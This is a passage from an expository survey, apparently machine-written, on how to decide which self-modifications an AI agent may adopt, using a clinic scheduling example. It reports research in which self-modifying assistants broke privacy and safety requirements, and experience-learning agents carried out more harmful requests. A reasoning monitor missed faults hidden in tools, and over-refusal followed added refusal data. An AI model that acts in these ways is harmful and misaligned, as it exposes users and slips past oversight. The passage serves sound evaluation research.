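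Requiring a change to pass every test can block harmless changes. If each test passes a harmless change 90% of the time and the tests are independent, a harmless change passes all three of the clinic's tests about 73% of the time. With ten parties, and so ten tests, that falls to about 35%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct the chance of missing a good change, not the chance of accepting a bad one.

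To keep the overall chance of missing a harmless change at β, each of m parties' tests can have a miss rate of only β/m. Wu and colleagues' formula for the number of observations then becomes

n > (2/ε²) ( √ln(1/α) + √ln(m/β) )²

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the numbers of paired observations per party are:

| Parties | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,441 | 52,756 | 211,022 |
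| 3 | 10,225 | 63,905 | 255,620 |
| 10 | 12,024 | 75,148 | 300,590 |

Going from one party to ten increases the required sample size by about 42%, but halving the margin quadruples it. If the clinic can score each scheduling problem for every party, it can use the same problems in all the tests, and a simulator could supply thousands of them. But if 40 night workers each had to rate one pair of rotas a week, collecting 10,225 ratings would take almost five years.

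The formula allows for the worst case, in which scores vary as widely as possible. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the margin is 5 points, the usual normal approximation requires only about 140 observations for one party and 250 for ten parties. The clinic could estimate the variation from earlier trials before deciding how many observations to collect.

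Passing these tests shows only that nobody loses much. To show that somebody also gains, the clinic needs another set of tests, at least one of which must pass. In this set, each extra party does add another chance of passing by luck, so the clinic should divide α among the parties.

The margin determines which trade-offs the clinic allows. With a margin of 5 points, A almost never passes because it takes 20 points from the night staff. C takes only 2, so it counts as harmless, and the agent will adopt C if it collects enough evidence. To exclude C, the clinic needs a margin of 2 points or less, which requires at least six times as many observations. Parties can have different margins, but a party with a wider margin can lose more.

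### Tolerated losses add up

Suppose the clinic sets the margin at 6 points. Each of the six small updates lowers the night staff's score by 5 points, so all six count as harmless, even though together they lower it from 50 to 20. The shared error budget doesn't prevent this because none of the six adoptions is an error by the test's standard.

Medical researchers use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline in the effectiveness of approved drugs, which can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers of medical software release updates under a plan it had approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether software might deteriorate in the same way.

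One standard for an acceptable update is in effect a Pareto test with margins. The new version can't be worse than the old one by more than a set margin on any measure, and it must be better on at least one. In simulations of this standard, software had to identify patients with a disease. It was judged on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it cleared. The margin was 5 points. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next.

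Every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty would lower each by 12.5 points, even though every update improves something and stays well within the margin. When Feng and colleagues compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, the software consistently ended up worse on both measures than when it started.

Comparing every candidate with the original version as well limits the total loss. With a margin of 6 points, the clinic's agent could adopt the first small update, which leaves the night staff at 45, but not the second, which would leave them at 40. But this protects only the starting level. If the night staff had since risen to 80, this comparison would still let them fall to 44. In a second simulation, where proposals alternately improved and deteriorated, a policy that compared them only with the original did about as badly as one that approved everything.

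Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. If the measurements are right, no party can then fall more than one margin below the best score it has had under any adopted version:

uᵢ(sₜ) ≥ max( uᵢ(s₀), …, uᵢ(sₜ₋₁) ) − ε

Comparing proposals with every earlier version controlled the deterioration in the first simulation. In the second, comparing them with only the latest version gave the best results on average, because that policy used less strict tests. At the clinic, comparing with every earlier version would also protect a party's temporary windfall, much as the Pareto test protects whatever a party already has.

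Like a shared error budget, the strictest form of the policy leaves less and less of the budget for later updates. Feng and colleagues avoid this by counting only the errors within a recent window, which is 15 time points long in their simulations. A manufacturer can then keep approving updates indefinitely, but the guarantee covers only one window at a time.

These procedures also control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. A clinic that hires new night staff, or gets busier in winter, can't rely on last year's comparison. It can at least keep the original version of its agent and run it on this year's scheduling problems.

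### Protecting what already works

Self-improving agents usually learn from their failures, but a change that fixes those failures can break something that worked before. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of this breakage an agent can tolerate and still improve overall. A harness is the agent's scaffold, along with its prompts and tools.

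Let Z be the current agent's failure rate, and let L be the amount that a change adds to the overall average score through its effect on failed tasks. Retained tasks are those that the agent already does successfully. If their scores change by no more than δ on average, counting gains and losses alike, then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Here δ is a limit on how much scores can change, not an error budget. An agent can safely adopt a change if L is greater than (1 − Z)δ, because the overall score must then rise even if scores fall on every retained task.

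Suppose each task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the limit on changes to retained tasks is 5 points. An agent that fails 20% of its tasks has to gain more than 4 points from those failed tasks, so it must fix over a fifth of them. At a failure rate of 5%, it has to gain more than 4.75 of a possible 5 points. At 4%, no change can qualify, because the agent would have to gain more than 4.8 points and only 4 are available.

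The rule therefore imposes a ceiling. If J is the agent's expected score and ε is the total allowance for measurement error, the rule can approve further improvement only while

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

In the example, the ceiling is a success rate of about 95% with perfect measurement, and lower otherwise. The agent may still be able to improve beyond it, but the rule can't confirm the improvement because it counts every candidate as doing as much damage as the limit allows.

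Cai and colleagues propose measuring each candidate's own losses on retained tasks and subtracting those instead. This can confirm improvements beyond the ceiling, but the remaining gains become smaller and harder to measure. In the worst case, the number of test runs needed grows at least as fast as the inverse of the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score.

A cautious rule can miss many good changes. In their experiment, agents produced 288 modifications for solving data-science problems, and only two passed validation. When the researchers evaluated the modifications on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target for improvement and retention. One rejected modification had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, but with only 48 validation tasks, the evidence supported a gain of at least 3.8, short of the required 5. Repeated runs on the separate tasks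 later supported a gain of at least 5.5.

The condition protects only the overall average, so a particular party can still lose. If a tenth of the retained tasks concern the night staff, an average change of 5 points across all retained tasks could mean an average loss of 50 points on theirs. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter limit that protects every group above a chosen size. Protecting groups as small as a tenth of the total can require about ten times as many observations.

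A margin also doesn't account for errors in the measure itself. Cai and colleagues show that if a measured score can differ from the true one by up to e, a measured change in the score can be wrong by up to 2e. If the clinic's measure of the night staff's welfare can be off by up to 5 points, a version that passes with a margin of 5 could lower their actual welfare by as much as 15.

### No automatic test is always right

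More data can't solve every problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always finishes can correctly decide, for every possible candidate, whether it is an improvement. Any such program must either accept some candidate that isn't an improvement, which makes it unsound, or reject some candidate that is, which makes it incomplete.

Suppose the clinic has a test that is meant to accept every Pareto improvement and nothing else. Someone could write a candidate that contains a copy of the test and runs that copy on the candidate itself. If the test accepts the candidate, the candidate behaves like the incumbent, at (50, 50, 50), so accepting it is a mistake because nobody gains. If the test rejects the candidate, the candidate behaves like B, at (52, 51, 50), so rejecting it is a mistake because it would have been a Pareto improvement.

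The argument applies to any ranking of behaviour, even an incomplete one, in which some achievable result is better than another, as B is better than the incumbent. It therefore still applies when the parties' scores are kept separate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs.

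They also rule out some possible workarounds. A program can't always succeed even if it only has to find one improvement among the proposals rather than judge them all. No randomised test can keep its error rate to a third or less on every candidate. Hiding the test makes it harder for the agent to construct a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to guarantee alone. A test that rejects every change is sound because it never accepts a bad one, and a test that accepts every change is complete because it never misses a good one. The Gödel machine's test is sound but misses infinitely many improvements. Wu and colleagues similarly limit false adoptions but don't promise to find every improvement, and their guarantee applies to a score that people can measure on sampled tasks.

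### What a limited test can guarantee

The impossibility result does not apply if the test considers only a fixed number of candidates, runs each for a fixed amount of time, and compares the results. The self-testing candidate can no longer defeat the test, because the full test takes longer than any one candidate is allowed to run. Such a test is sound and complete, but only for what the candidates do within the time limit.

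Moser and colleagues show how misleading that score can be over several updates. Suppose an agent has six tasks and can solve them all, but too slowly to finish any within the limit. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another:

| Updates adopted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with more time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

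The test accepts every update because the agent keeps solving more tasks in time, even though the number it can solve at all falls by half. Nobody has tried to cheat the test, and its measurements are correct.

Separate scores for each party might not reveal the loss. If the three abandoned tasks all mattered to the night staff, the test would have recorded them as unsolved from the beginning, so the night staff's score would stay at zero and every update would pass the Pareto test with no margin. Similarly, a clinic that tries each version for a month could miss exhaustion that builds up over a year.

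Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary test short and occasionally running a longer one. If the clinic also ran the original version in the longer test, it would find that the agent could once do all six tasks and can now do only three. The longer test catches only losses that appear before it ends, and nobody yet knows how quickly losses could accumulate if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

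The agent's later ability to learn needs protection too. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that can keep expanding the range of patterns their models can fit. Each expansion may improve current results, but if the range grows without limit, the agent can lose any guarantee that what it learns from limited data will hold for new cases. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the model's complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. As with the time limit, the guarantee depends on restricting how the agent can change.

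Moser and colleagues' theorems cover only fully automatic tests, not procedures that consult people. The clinic could use its tests to reject candidates automatically, then show the night staff the ones that pass. The staff might recognise a rota that would wear them out by spring, which a month's scores could not show, though the theorems don't guarantee that they would.

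## Do added objectives protect people in practice?

A clinic can check whether a change harms an interest only if it measures that interest. Some researchers have recently measured harms that weren't considered in deciding which changes an agent kept. Others have added safety or security to the score to see whether that prevents such harms.

### A useful habit in the wrong place

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a personal assistant that could change its standing instructions, the way it handled memory, and its tools and skills. It had access to 89 files containing a fictional user's emails, appointments, finances, health records and travel plans. The assistant first did a series of ordinary tasks and could modify itself in response to feedback on how well it had completed them. The experimenters then switched self-modification off and set new tasks in which its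 new habits might do harm. All of these tasks could be completed safely, but the assistant never received feedback on safety, so safety was not part of what it was trying to improve.

In one case, the assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request. This is convenient when the assistant answers its own user, but it can expose the user's records when the assistant answers an employer.

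For comparison, copies that couldn't modify themselves did the same tasks. Across three language models, self-modification raised the share of test tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The self-modifying assistants broke a safety requirement in 316 of the 720 tests (43.9%), and the copies never did.

That contrast exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues' software reworded each task up to five times in search of a version on which the modified assistant failed and the copy didn't. Across all the versions it tried, the modified assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though the search still favoured tasks likely to cause trouble. The experiment therefore shows that self-modification can cause these failures, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

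Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. Das and colleagues also built a monitor to stop harmful answers by reading one model's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe answers. For tools and skills, it caught only 54.8% of harmful answers, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was inside the tool. A clinic that reviewed only its agent's reasons for a rota could miss the same kind of fault in its scheduling software.

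### Learning to act and learning to refuse

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a loss of safety without searching for tasks that would reveal one. Their agents stored lessons from harmless web and household tasks and consulted a few relevant ones before each new task. The language model itself stayed the same. The experimenters then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many they carried out, with these results for four of the seven models:

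| Model | Web requests, before | Web requests, after | Household requests, before | Household requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful requests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

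Zhao and colleagues think this happens because lessons from completed tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain it, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where agents kept adding lessons as they worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions, close to its original 37%. Retrieving more lessons at a time also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

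The experimenters then added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When that experience included refusals, unsafe actions rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse. This made potential victims of harmful requests safer but gave people with legitimate requests worse service. An acceptance test that measured only unsafe actions or only completed tasks would not show that improving one had worsened the other.

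### When the people a system fails are rare

A single score can also hide a system's failure at the task it measures. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised its own method for detecting symptoms in clinical text. From one round to the next, it could go from finding every case of a symptom to finding none. The swings were worst for the rarest condition, brain fog after COVID, which 3% of patients had. At one point the system was 95% accurate on brain fog even though it had found no cases.

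Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly. Since 3% of the patients have brain fog, a program that always answered "no" would score 97%. A program that found every case but wrongly flagged 4% of the other patients would score about 96%. If accuracy were the acceptance test, the agent would replace the useful program with the useless one. A separate score for the patients with brain fog would rise from 0% to 100% if the agent replaced the useless program with the useful one.

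The hospital's researchers tried adding a second AI agent to guide the revisions. This agent made the swings worse because it pushed the system to report more cases, then had to correct for too many false alarms. They got better results by letting the process finish and having an agent pick the best version from the whole run. The selected version did much better than experts' word lists on brain fog and slightly better on chest pain. The result still depends on the measure used to pick the best version, since choosing by accuracy alone could select the program that always outputs "no".

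People whom a system serves badly may also stop using it. If members of a minority leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the system may serve those who remain even worse. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues analysed this problem in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They proposed training for the worst-served users instead of the average one, using a method that doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

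Suppose the clinic has 900 daytime patients who would rate its service at 60 and 100 evening patients who would rate it at 40, for an average of 58. If all the evening patients leave, the average rises to 60, although nobody's care has improved. A separate score for each party has a similar weakness if it covers only the people still there. The night staff's average could rise because the most exhausted had resigned. To avoid this, the clinic would have to keep counting people after they left.

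### What the score leaves open

Two versions of an agent can get the same score in very different ways, so designers might try to influence an agent through its instructions as well as its score. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested short statements of values based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. "Openness" favours bold new approaches, "conservation" favours caution and continuity, "self-enhancement" is about achievement, and "self-transcendence" is about concern for others.

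The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and wrote programs for six tasks, including fitting circles into a square, playing the puzzle game 2048 and deciding whether two records described the same product. Each combination of statement and task had ten runs of fifteen rounds. Every round began with the previous round's saved code and the original statement of values. A separate program scored the results on data the agent hadn't seen.

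Liang and colleagues used Cliff's delta to compare runs that had each values statement with runs that had none. Cliff's delta is the chance that a run with the statement scores higher than a run without it, minus the chance that it scores lower. The table gives the results for all six tasks together. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference in average scores at least as large as the observed one if the statement had no effect.

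| Statement | Cliff's delta | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | −0.06 | 0.355 |

If there are no ties, a delta of +0.38 means a run with the openness statement beats a run with no values about 69% of the time, and −0.27 means a run with the conservation statement beats one about 37% of the time. The effects varied by task. For example, self-transcendence had a delta of +0.56 for fitting circles into a square and −0.88 for 2048.

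The statements also changed how the programs worked. In a programming-contest problem, all the openness agents replaced a kind of search that all the conservation agents kept. Openness generally led to longer and more complicated programs. On the two tasks where language models reviewed the code, they rated the openness programs as harder to maintain on average, though the ratings overlapped. Whoever maintains the code also has a stake, and the task score doesn't account for their interests. Openness may have raised the score partly through changes that make their work harder.

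On the contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own values in every round. Score differences between the statements shrank to about a third of their previous size. Agents that started with openness did worse than when their values were fixed, and those that started with conservation did better. Most of the revised statements became very specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. An instruction to consider the night staff might likewise turn into advice about filling appointments if the clinic's agent could edit it. The clinic could restore the original wording before every round, as the experimenters did in their main runs.

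None of the six tasks affected anybody's welfare, so these results don't show that a statement of values would protect people. Even if such a statement survives revision, it may not affect what an agent does. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own instructions with no outside score. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the instructions over 54 runs, one of them more than 100 revisions long. But Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not how the models behaved. The clinic's agent could keep a sentence about fairness to night staff while still filling their evenings.

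### Security as a separate objective

A measured objective gives the agent a reason to reject changes, which a written value may not do. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this to coding agents, which can write programs that work but are easy to attack. The system changes the agent's harness and scores each version separately on functionality (the share of programs that pass their tests) and security (the share that withstand a known attack).

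The system keeps one incumbent for each of several weightings of the two scores. A language model proposes a change based on an incumbent's failures. The new version can replace an incumbent if its weighted Chebyshev distance is smaller under that incumbent's weights. At the end, the system selects one version by the maximin rule.

Yu and colleagues compared this with other acceptance rules on 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, a set of programming tasks based on real software. The rules shared the same starting harness and methods for making changes. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the resulting programs worked, were secure, or were both:

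| Acceptance rule | Worked | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The hard constraint set a minimum standard, and security ended only 3.3 points above where it started. Yu and colleagues explain that such a rule rejects versions below the minimum but does not rank those above it. A minimum for the night staff's score would likewise give the clinic's agent no reason to improve a rota that already met it.

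These 30 tasks had guided the search, so Yu and colleagues also tested the finished agents on 30 others that involved unfamiliar types of crash. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points in security on the original tasks and 20 on the new ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method, with functionality and security combined into one score, gained 20 points on the original tasks and none on the new ones. Another method, which considered only functionality, ended 3.4 points less secure than the unchanged agent. Each task is worth about 3.3 points, so that last difference amounts to about one task, while Harmony Harness's gain of 20 points amounts to about six. The figures are averages of three runs.

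Separate scores don't explain all of this advantage. Harmony Harness also stores general improvements apart from those specific to one benchmark, and assembles a suitable set of components for each new task. Without these two features, the system produced working and secure programs on 63.3% of the original tasks, compared with 70% for the weighted sum with both features.

On another benchmark, with 357 tasks in five programming languages, the share of secure programs rose by 15.5 points, but the share that worked fell by 2 points. Functionality declined in three of the languages. People who needed those programs might accept that trade, but it would fail a strict Pareto test on the two scores.

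The objectives conflicted less on SecRepoBench. By the last generation, one version had the best score on both, so nobody had to trade one objective off against the other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a choice like the clinic's between B and C, where some parties can gain more only if another loses.

Keeping several versions can also stop an agent from losing protection it already had. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compares ways of searching for harnesses that resist attacks and remain useful, with up to 128 new versions per search. A search that used Pareto comparisons and could return to earlier versions found a harness on which 9.3% of attacks succeeded. Another search always built on its latest version. It produced almost twice as many versions that were useful enough, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded on the best of them, and the attack success rate had risen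 to 44.1% by the end of the search.

### Safety with limits on what else may decline

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that makes a language model safer over several rounds, using an acceptance test with explicit limits on losses. In each round, the system attacks the current model to find its weaknesses, tries various ways of training it to resist, and selects one of the resulting models. A GPT-4o agent guides these experiments, so the model being trained doesn't design its own improvements. The procedure and the test stay fixed.

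A candidate c may replace the current model s only if it meets three conditions, where s₀ is the model before the first round:

- safety(c) > safety(s)
- compliance(c) ≥ compliance(s₀) − ε
- instructions(c) ≥ instructions(s₀) − ε

Compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers. The last condition concerns how well the model follows instructions. Both limits use the same margin, ε. Among the candidates that pass, the system selects the one with the largest safety gain.

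Because the limits refer to the original model, they stop small losses from accumulating but don't protect later gains.

Zheng and colleagues tried the method on four models. The table gives scores before and after, in per cent. The attacks are from X-Teaming, a method that adapts over a conversation and wasn't used in training. The last column is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

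| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Instructions followed | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 94.5 → 93.2 | 83.8 → 86.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 | 86.5 → 84.8 | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 95.8 → 93.7 | 87.4 → 88.4 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 90.1 → 88.3 | 72.2 → 73.7 |

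With ReSI, the average share of successful attacks fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. The share of harmless requests answered rose for two of the models and fell by 2.8 points for the other two. A3, another safety-training method, lowered that share for all four models, by 3.6 to 5.6 points. ReSI's limit on losses may have helped, but ReSI also differs from A3 in how it chooses its training data and methods.

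All four models became slightly worse at following instructions. Ministral also lost 5 points on the science questions and 3.3 on a broader test of knowledge. Neither test was among the conditions for accepting a candidate. The other three models scored the same or higher on the science questions. Each comparison comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

The process ended after one to three accepted updates, when no further candidate met all three conditions. The experiment shows that such limits can allow large gains in safety, but it was too short to show how they would work over dozens of updates.

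### Whom do these objectives protect?

The experiments give fairly good evidence that adding an objective can protect what it measures, and that an agent may still sacrifice something else. They give much less evidence about whether added objectives can protect one group of people from changes that benefit another. Security, compliance and instruction-following are properties of a system, and nobody in the experiments represented the people who depend on those properties.

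These properties matter to people, since secure software protects its users and a model that answers harmless requests is more useful. But an average doesn't show who is affected by the failures. Suppose 4% of a model's harmless requests come from nurses asking about dangerous doses of medicine. The model could refuse every one of them and still answer 96% of harmless requests. If it answered the nurses and refused the same number of harmless requests from other people, its score would be the same. To protect the nurses, the test would need a separate score for them, just as the clinical system needed one for patients with brain fog.

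None of these studies tried a Pareto test with real stakeholders over repeated self-modifications. The methods described earlier don't provide that evidence either, because GEPA's Pareto front compares prompts task by task and the stakeholders who vote in Lark are simulated. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that evaluations of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedures focused more on capability gains than on whether required constraints held at the same time.

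### What a study with real stakeholders would measure

Such a study could compare clinics that start with the same scheduling agent but use different acceptance tests. In one group, the agents would maximise an equal-weight average of all the parties' scores, and in another they would use a Pareto test with a margin. A third group would keep the original agent unchanged. As in SEABench, this control group would help separate the effects of self-modification from those of other changes, such as a busy winter. Each test would need several clinics because staff can't work two rotas at once.

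After every adopted change, the researchers would compare each party's score with its starting level and its best level so far. They would also record:

- the largest individual losses within each party, including those of people who had left
- the gains that other parties missed when the test rejected a change
- effects on a party deliberately left out of the test, such as the nearby hospital
- delayed effects, such as exhaustion after several months

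These measurements would show whether the protection worked and what its downsides were. The researchers could check the staff's ratings against records of late rota changes and short breaks between shifts, in case people exaggerated their losses to block a change.

The study would take a long time. Testing one candidate with all three parties takes about 194 comparisons from each, assuming a margin of 5 points and the same error rates and standard deviation as in the earlier example. If 40 night workers each compared one pair of rotas a week, this would take about five weeks for one candidate and almost two years for twenty. Simulated staff could answer in minutes, but the researchers would still have to check those answers against real night workers' views.

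## Who decides whose interests count?

Before researchers can compare acceptance tests in real clinics, somebody has to decide who counts as a party, how to score each party's interests, and what to compare the scores with. Each way of judging an agent's changes depends on those decisions:

| Method | What being on the list gives a party | What the clinic must measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
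| One utility function | A weight | Each party's utility, on a common scale | None for a plain sum, a zero point if it uses logarithms |
| Pareto test | A veto | Whether each party gains or loses | The incumbent |
| Several objectives | An objective | A score for each objective | Any floor in the rule for choosing |
| Bargaining or voting | A seat or a vote | Each party's utilities or rankings | What happens without an agreement |

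A plain sum needs no baseline because adding 10 points to the night staff's score under every version doesn't change which version has the highest total. But it still needs a list of parties, and no method produces that list.

### The operator and everyone else

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two common meanings of "aligned" AI. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that creates and controls it. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people using a social network, learns that it is making them more politically polarised, and carries on. The system does what its operator wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

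The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. The clinic's management, as the operator, has a reason to care about patients, who can go elsewhere, and some reason to care about the night staff, who can resign. The nearby hospital can't do either. Measuring the effect on its emergency department would cost the clinic money, and adding a party to a Pareto test never lets more changes pass. Korinek and Balwit write that social alignment "may be an afterthought" for a system's creator. They add that an operator may not know about a harm and may have too little incentive to find out. The people most likely to be missing from the list are therefore those who bear the side effects and can't make the operator compensate them.

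Governments can change that incentive. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxes on harmful effects and impact assessments like those many governments require before someone builds a highway or an airport. Suppose candidate C sends 30 extra patients a month to the emergency department, A sends none, and the clinic has to pay for their treatment. If the payment lowers management's score by 3 points, C's equal-weight average falls from 56 to 55, still above A's 51.7. A overtakes C only if management's score falls by more than 13 points. Either way, the payment achieves its aim of making the agent count the harm to the hospital, which has no weight of its own, even if the harm still occurs.

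Laws that bind only the operator are enough if the operator obeys them and the system does what the operator intends. If either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit recommend imposing rules on AI systems directly. They note that this can make some rules easier to enforce, since checking an algorithm for bias is easier than checking the separate decisions of many loan officers.

Listing everyone the agent affects would go too far, though. If the clinic shortens its queues, a rival clinic may lose patients, and a veto would let it block the improvement. Korinek and Balwit point out that society generally lets companies harm their competitors this way, as long as they obey the law and consumers benefit. Somebody therefore has to decide which harms count, as well as identify who is harmed. Korinek and Balwit would hold an AI system only to the choices on which society broadly agrees, and they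 expect larger groups to agree on less. People might agree that the night staff's rest counts and the rival's lost income doesn't, but disagree about whether to count the interests of partners who look after the children during a late shift.

### Does it matter who is asked?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on how much a ranking depends on who supplies it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English, but the sample included UK and US groups that roughly matched each country's census.

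The models' rankings varied with the participants. Compared with their overall positions, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among people in Africa, Llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the US. The rankings also varied with the subject. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

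Part of this variation comes from people rating the same words differently. In 40 cases, two or more people rated the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest ratings differed by 35 points on average. One greeting received scores of 1, 24 and 100. When the same person rated identical answers, the average difference was only about 6 points. There are few cases, and many are greetings. Some people may also use the scale more generously than others.

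Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a panel of participants, picked the model that the panel rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. In the US sample, models chosen by panels of 100 white people tended to suit the population as a whole better than models chosen by representative panels, but they suited non-white participants less well. Anyone who judged the panels by the overall average would have preferred the all-white ones. Even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the US conversations in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among four models. The panels chose among existing models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on each panel's ratings.

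The method of combining the ratings mattered less. Kirk and colleagues tried several, including average scores, win rates and the Elo system used in chess, and the ranking changed mostly in the middle, while the top and bottom stayed fairly stable. The results may not be as stable in the clinic, where each party prefers a different candidate and the choice between A, B and C depends heavily on how those preferences are combined.

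More recent work with newer models has produced similar results. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, came first among older people in both regions studied. A clinic that balanced its panel by ethnicity could still get a misleading answer if most of the panel were under 30. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which draws on the same project's 174,000 votes, also finds substantial disagreement between groups of voters on LMArena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers.

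A representative panel's choices can still reveal little about what people disagree on if the options are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the preferences of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models. To get more varied answers, the researchers changed how they generated them before collecting 233,319 comparisons. Similarly, if the clinic's agent proposes only versions like B, which leave the night shifts as they are, the night staff could vote every week without the agent learning anything about which evenings they want free.

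### People who cannot speak for themselves

Nobody can recruit the people who will work nights at the clinic in ten years. It is also hard to find patients who might come if the hours were different, or people who never use the clinic but share its emergency department.

One way to represent a missing party is to use a proxy, such as the number of emergency visits. A proxy takes little effort and needs nobody's cooperation, but it is subject to Goodhart's law. Another way is to appoint a trustee who speaks or votes for the missing party. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. A trustee can notice harms that no proxy covers, but future people can't dismiss a trustee who misjudges their interests. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar danger with a perfectly altruistic operator,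 who becomes a dictator if society's preferences differ from what the operator believes they are.

The clinic could also adopt fixed protections, such as eleven hours of rest between shifts. Korinek and Balwit treat rights as a way to record what society agrees on while leaving other choices open. A right to rest applies to whoever holds the job, so the clinic doesn't need to know who that will be or how many of management's points an hour of sleep is worth. But somebody has to foresee the harm each protection is meant to prevent, and the rule about rest would not stop the agent from changing every shift at a day's notice.

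Future people pose another problem for any test that forbids losses. Suppose a harsher rota drives away some applicants, and the clinic hires Dana instead. Dana isn't worse off under the harsher rota, because under the gentler one she wouldn't have the job. Philosophers call the version of this puzzle in which a choice affects who is born the non-identity problem. The clinic can avoid this problem by listing a position, "whoever works nights in five years", instead of a person. Pu and colleagues similarly recommend that fairness studies follow a fixed reference population as well as the changing population the system serves, so that a change in who is present isn't mistaken for a change in how the system treats people.

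### A loss compared with what?

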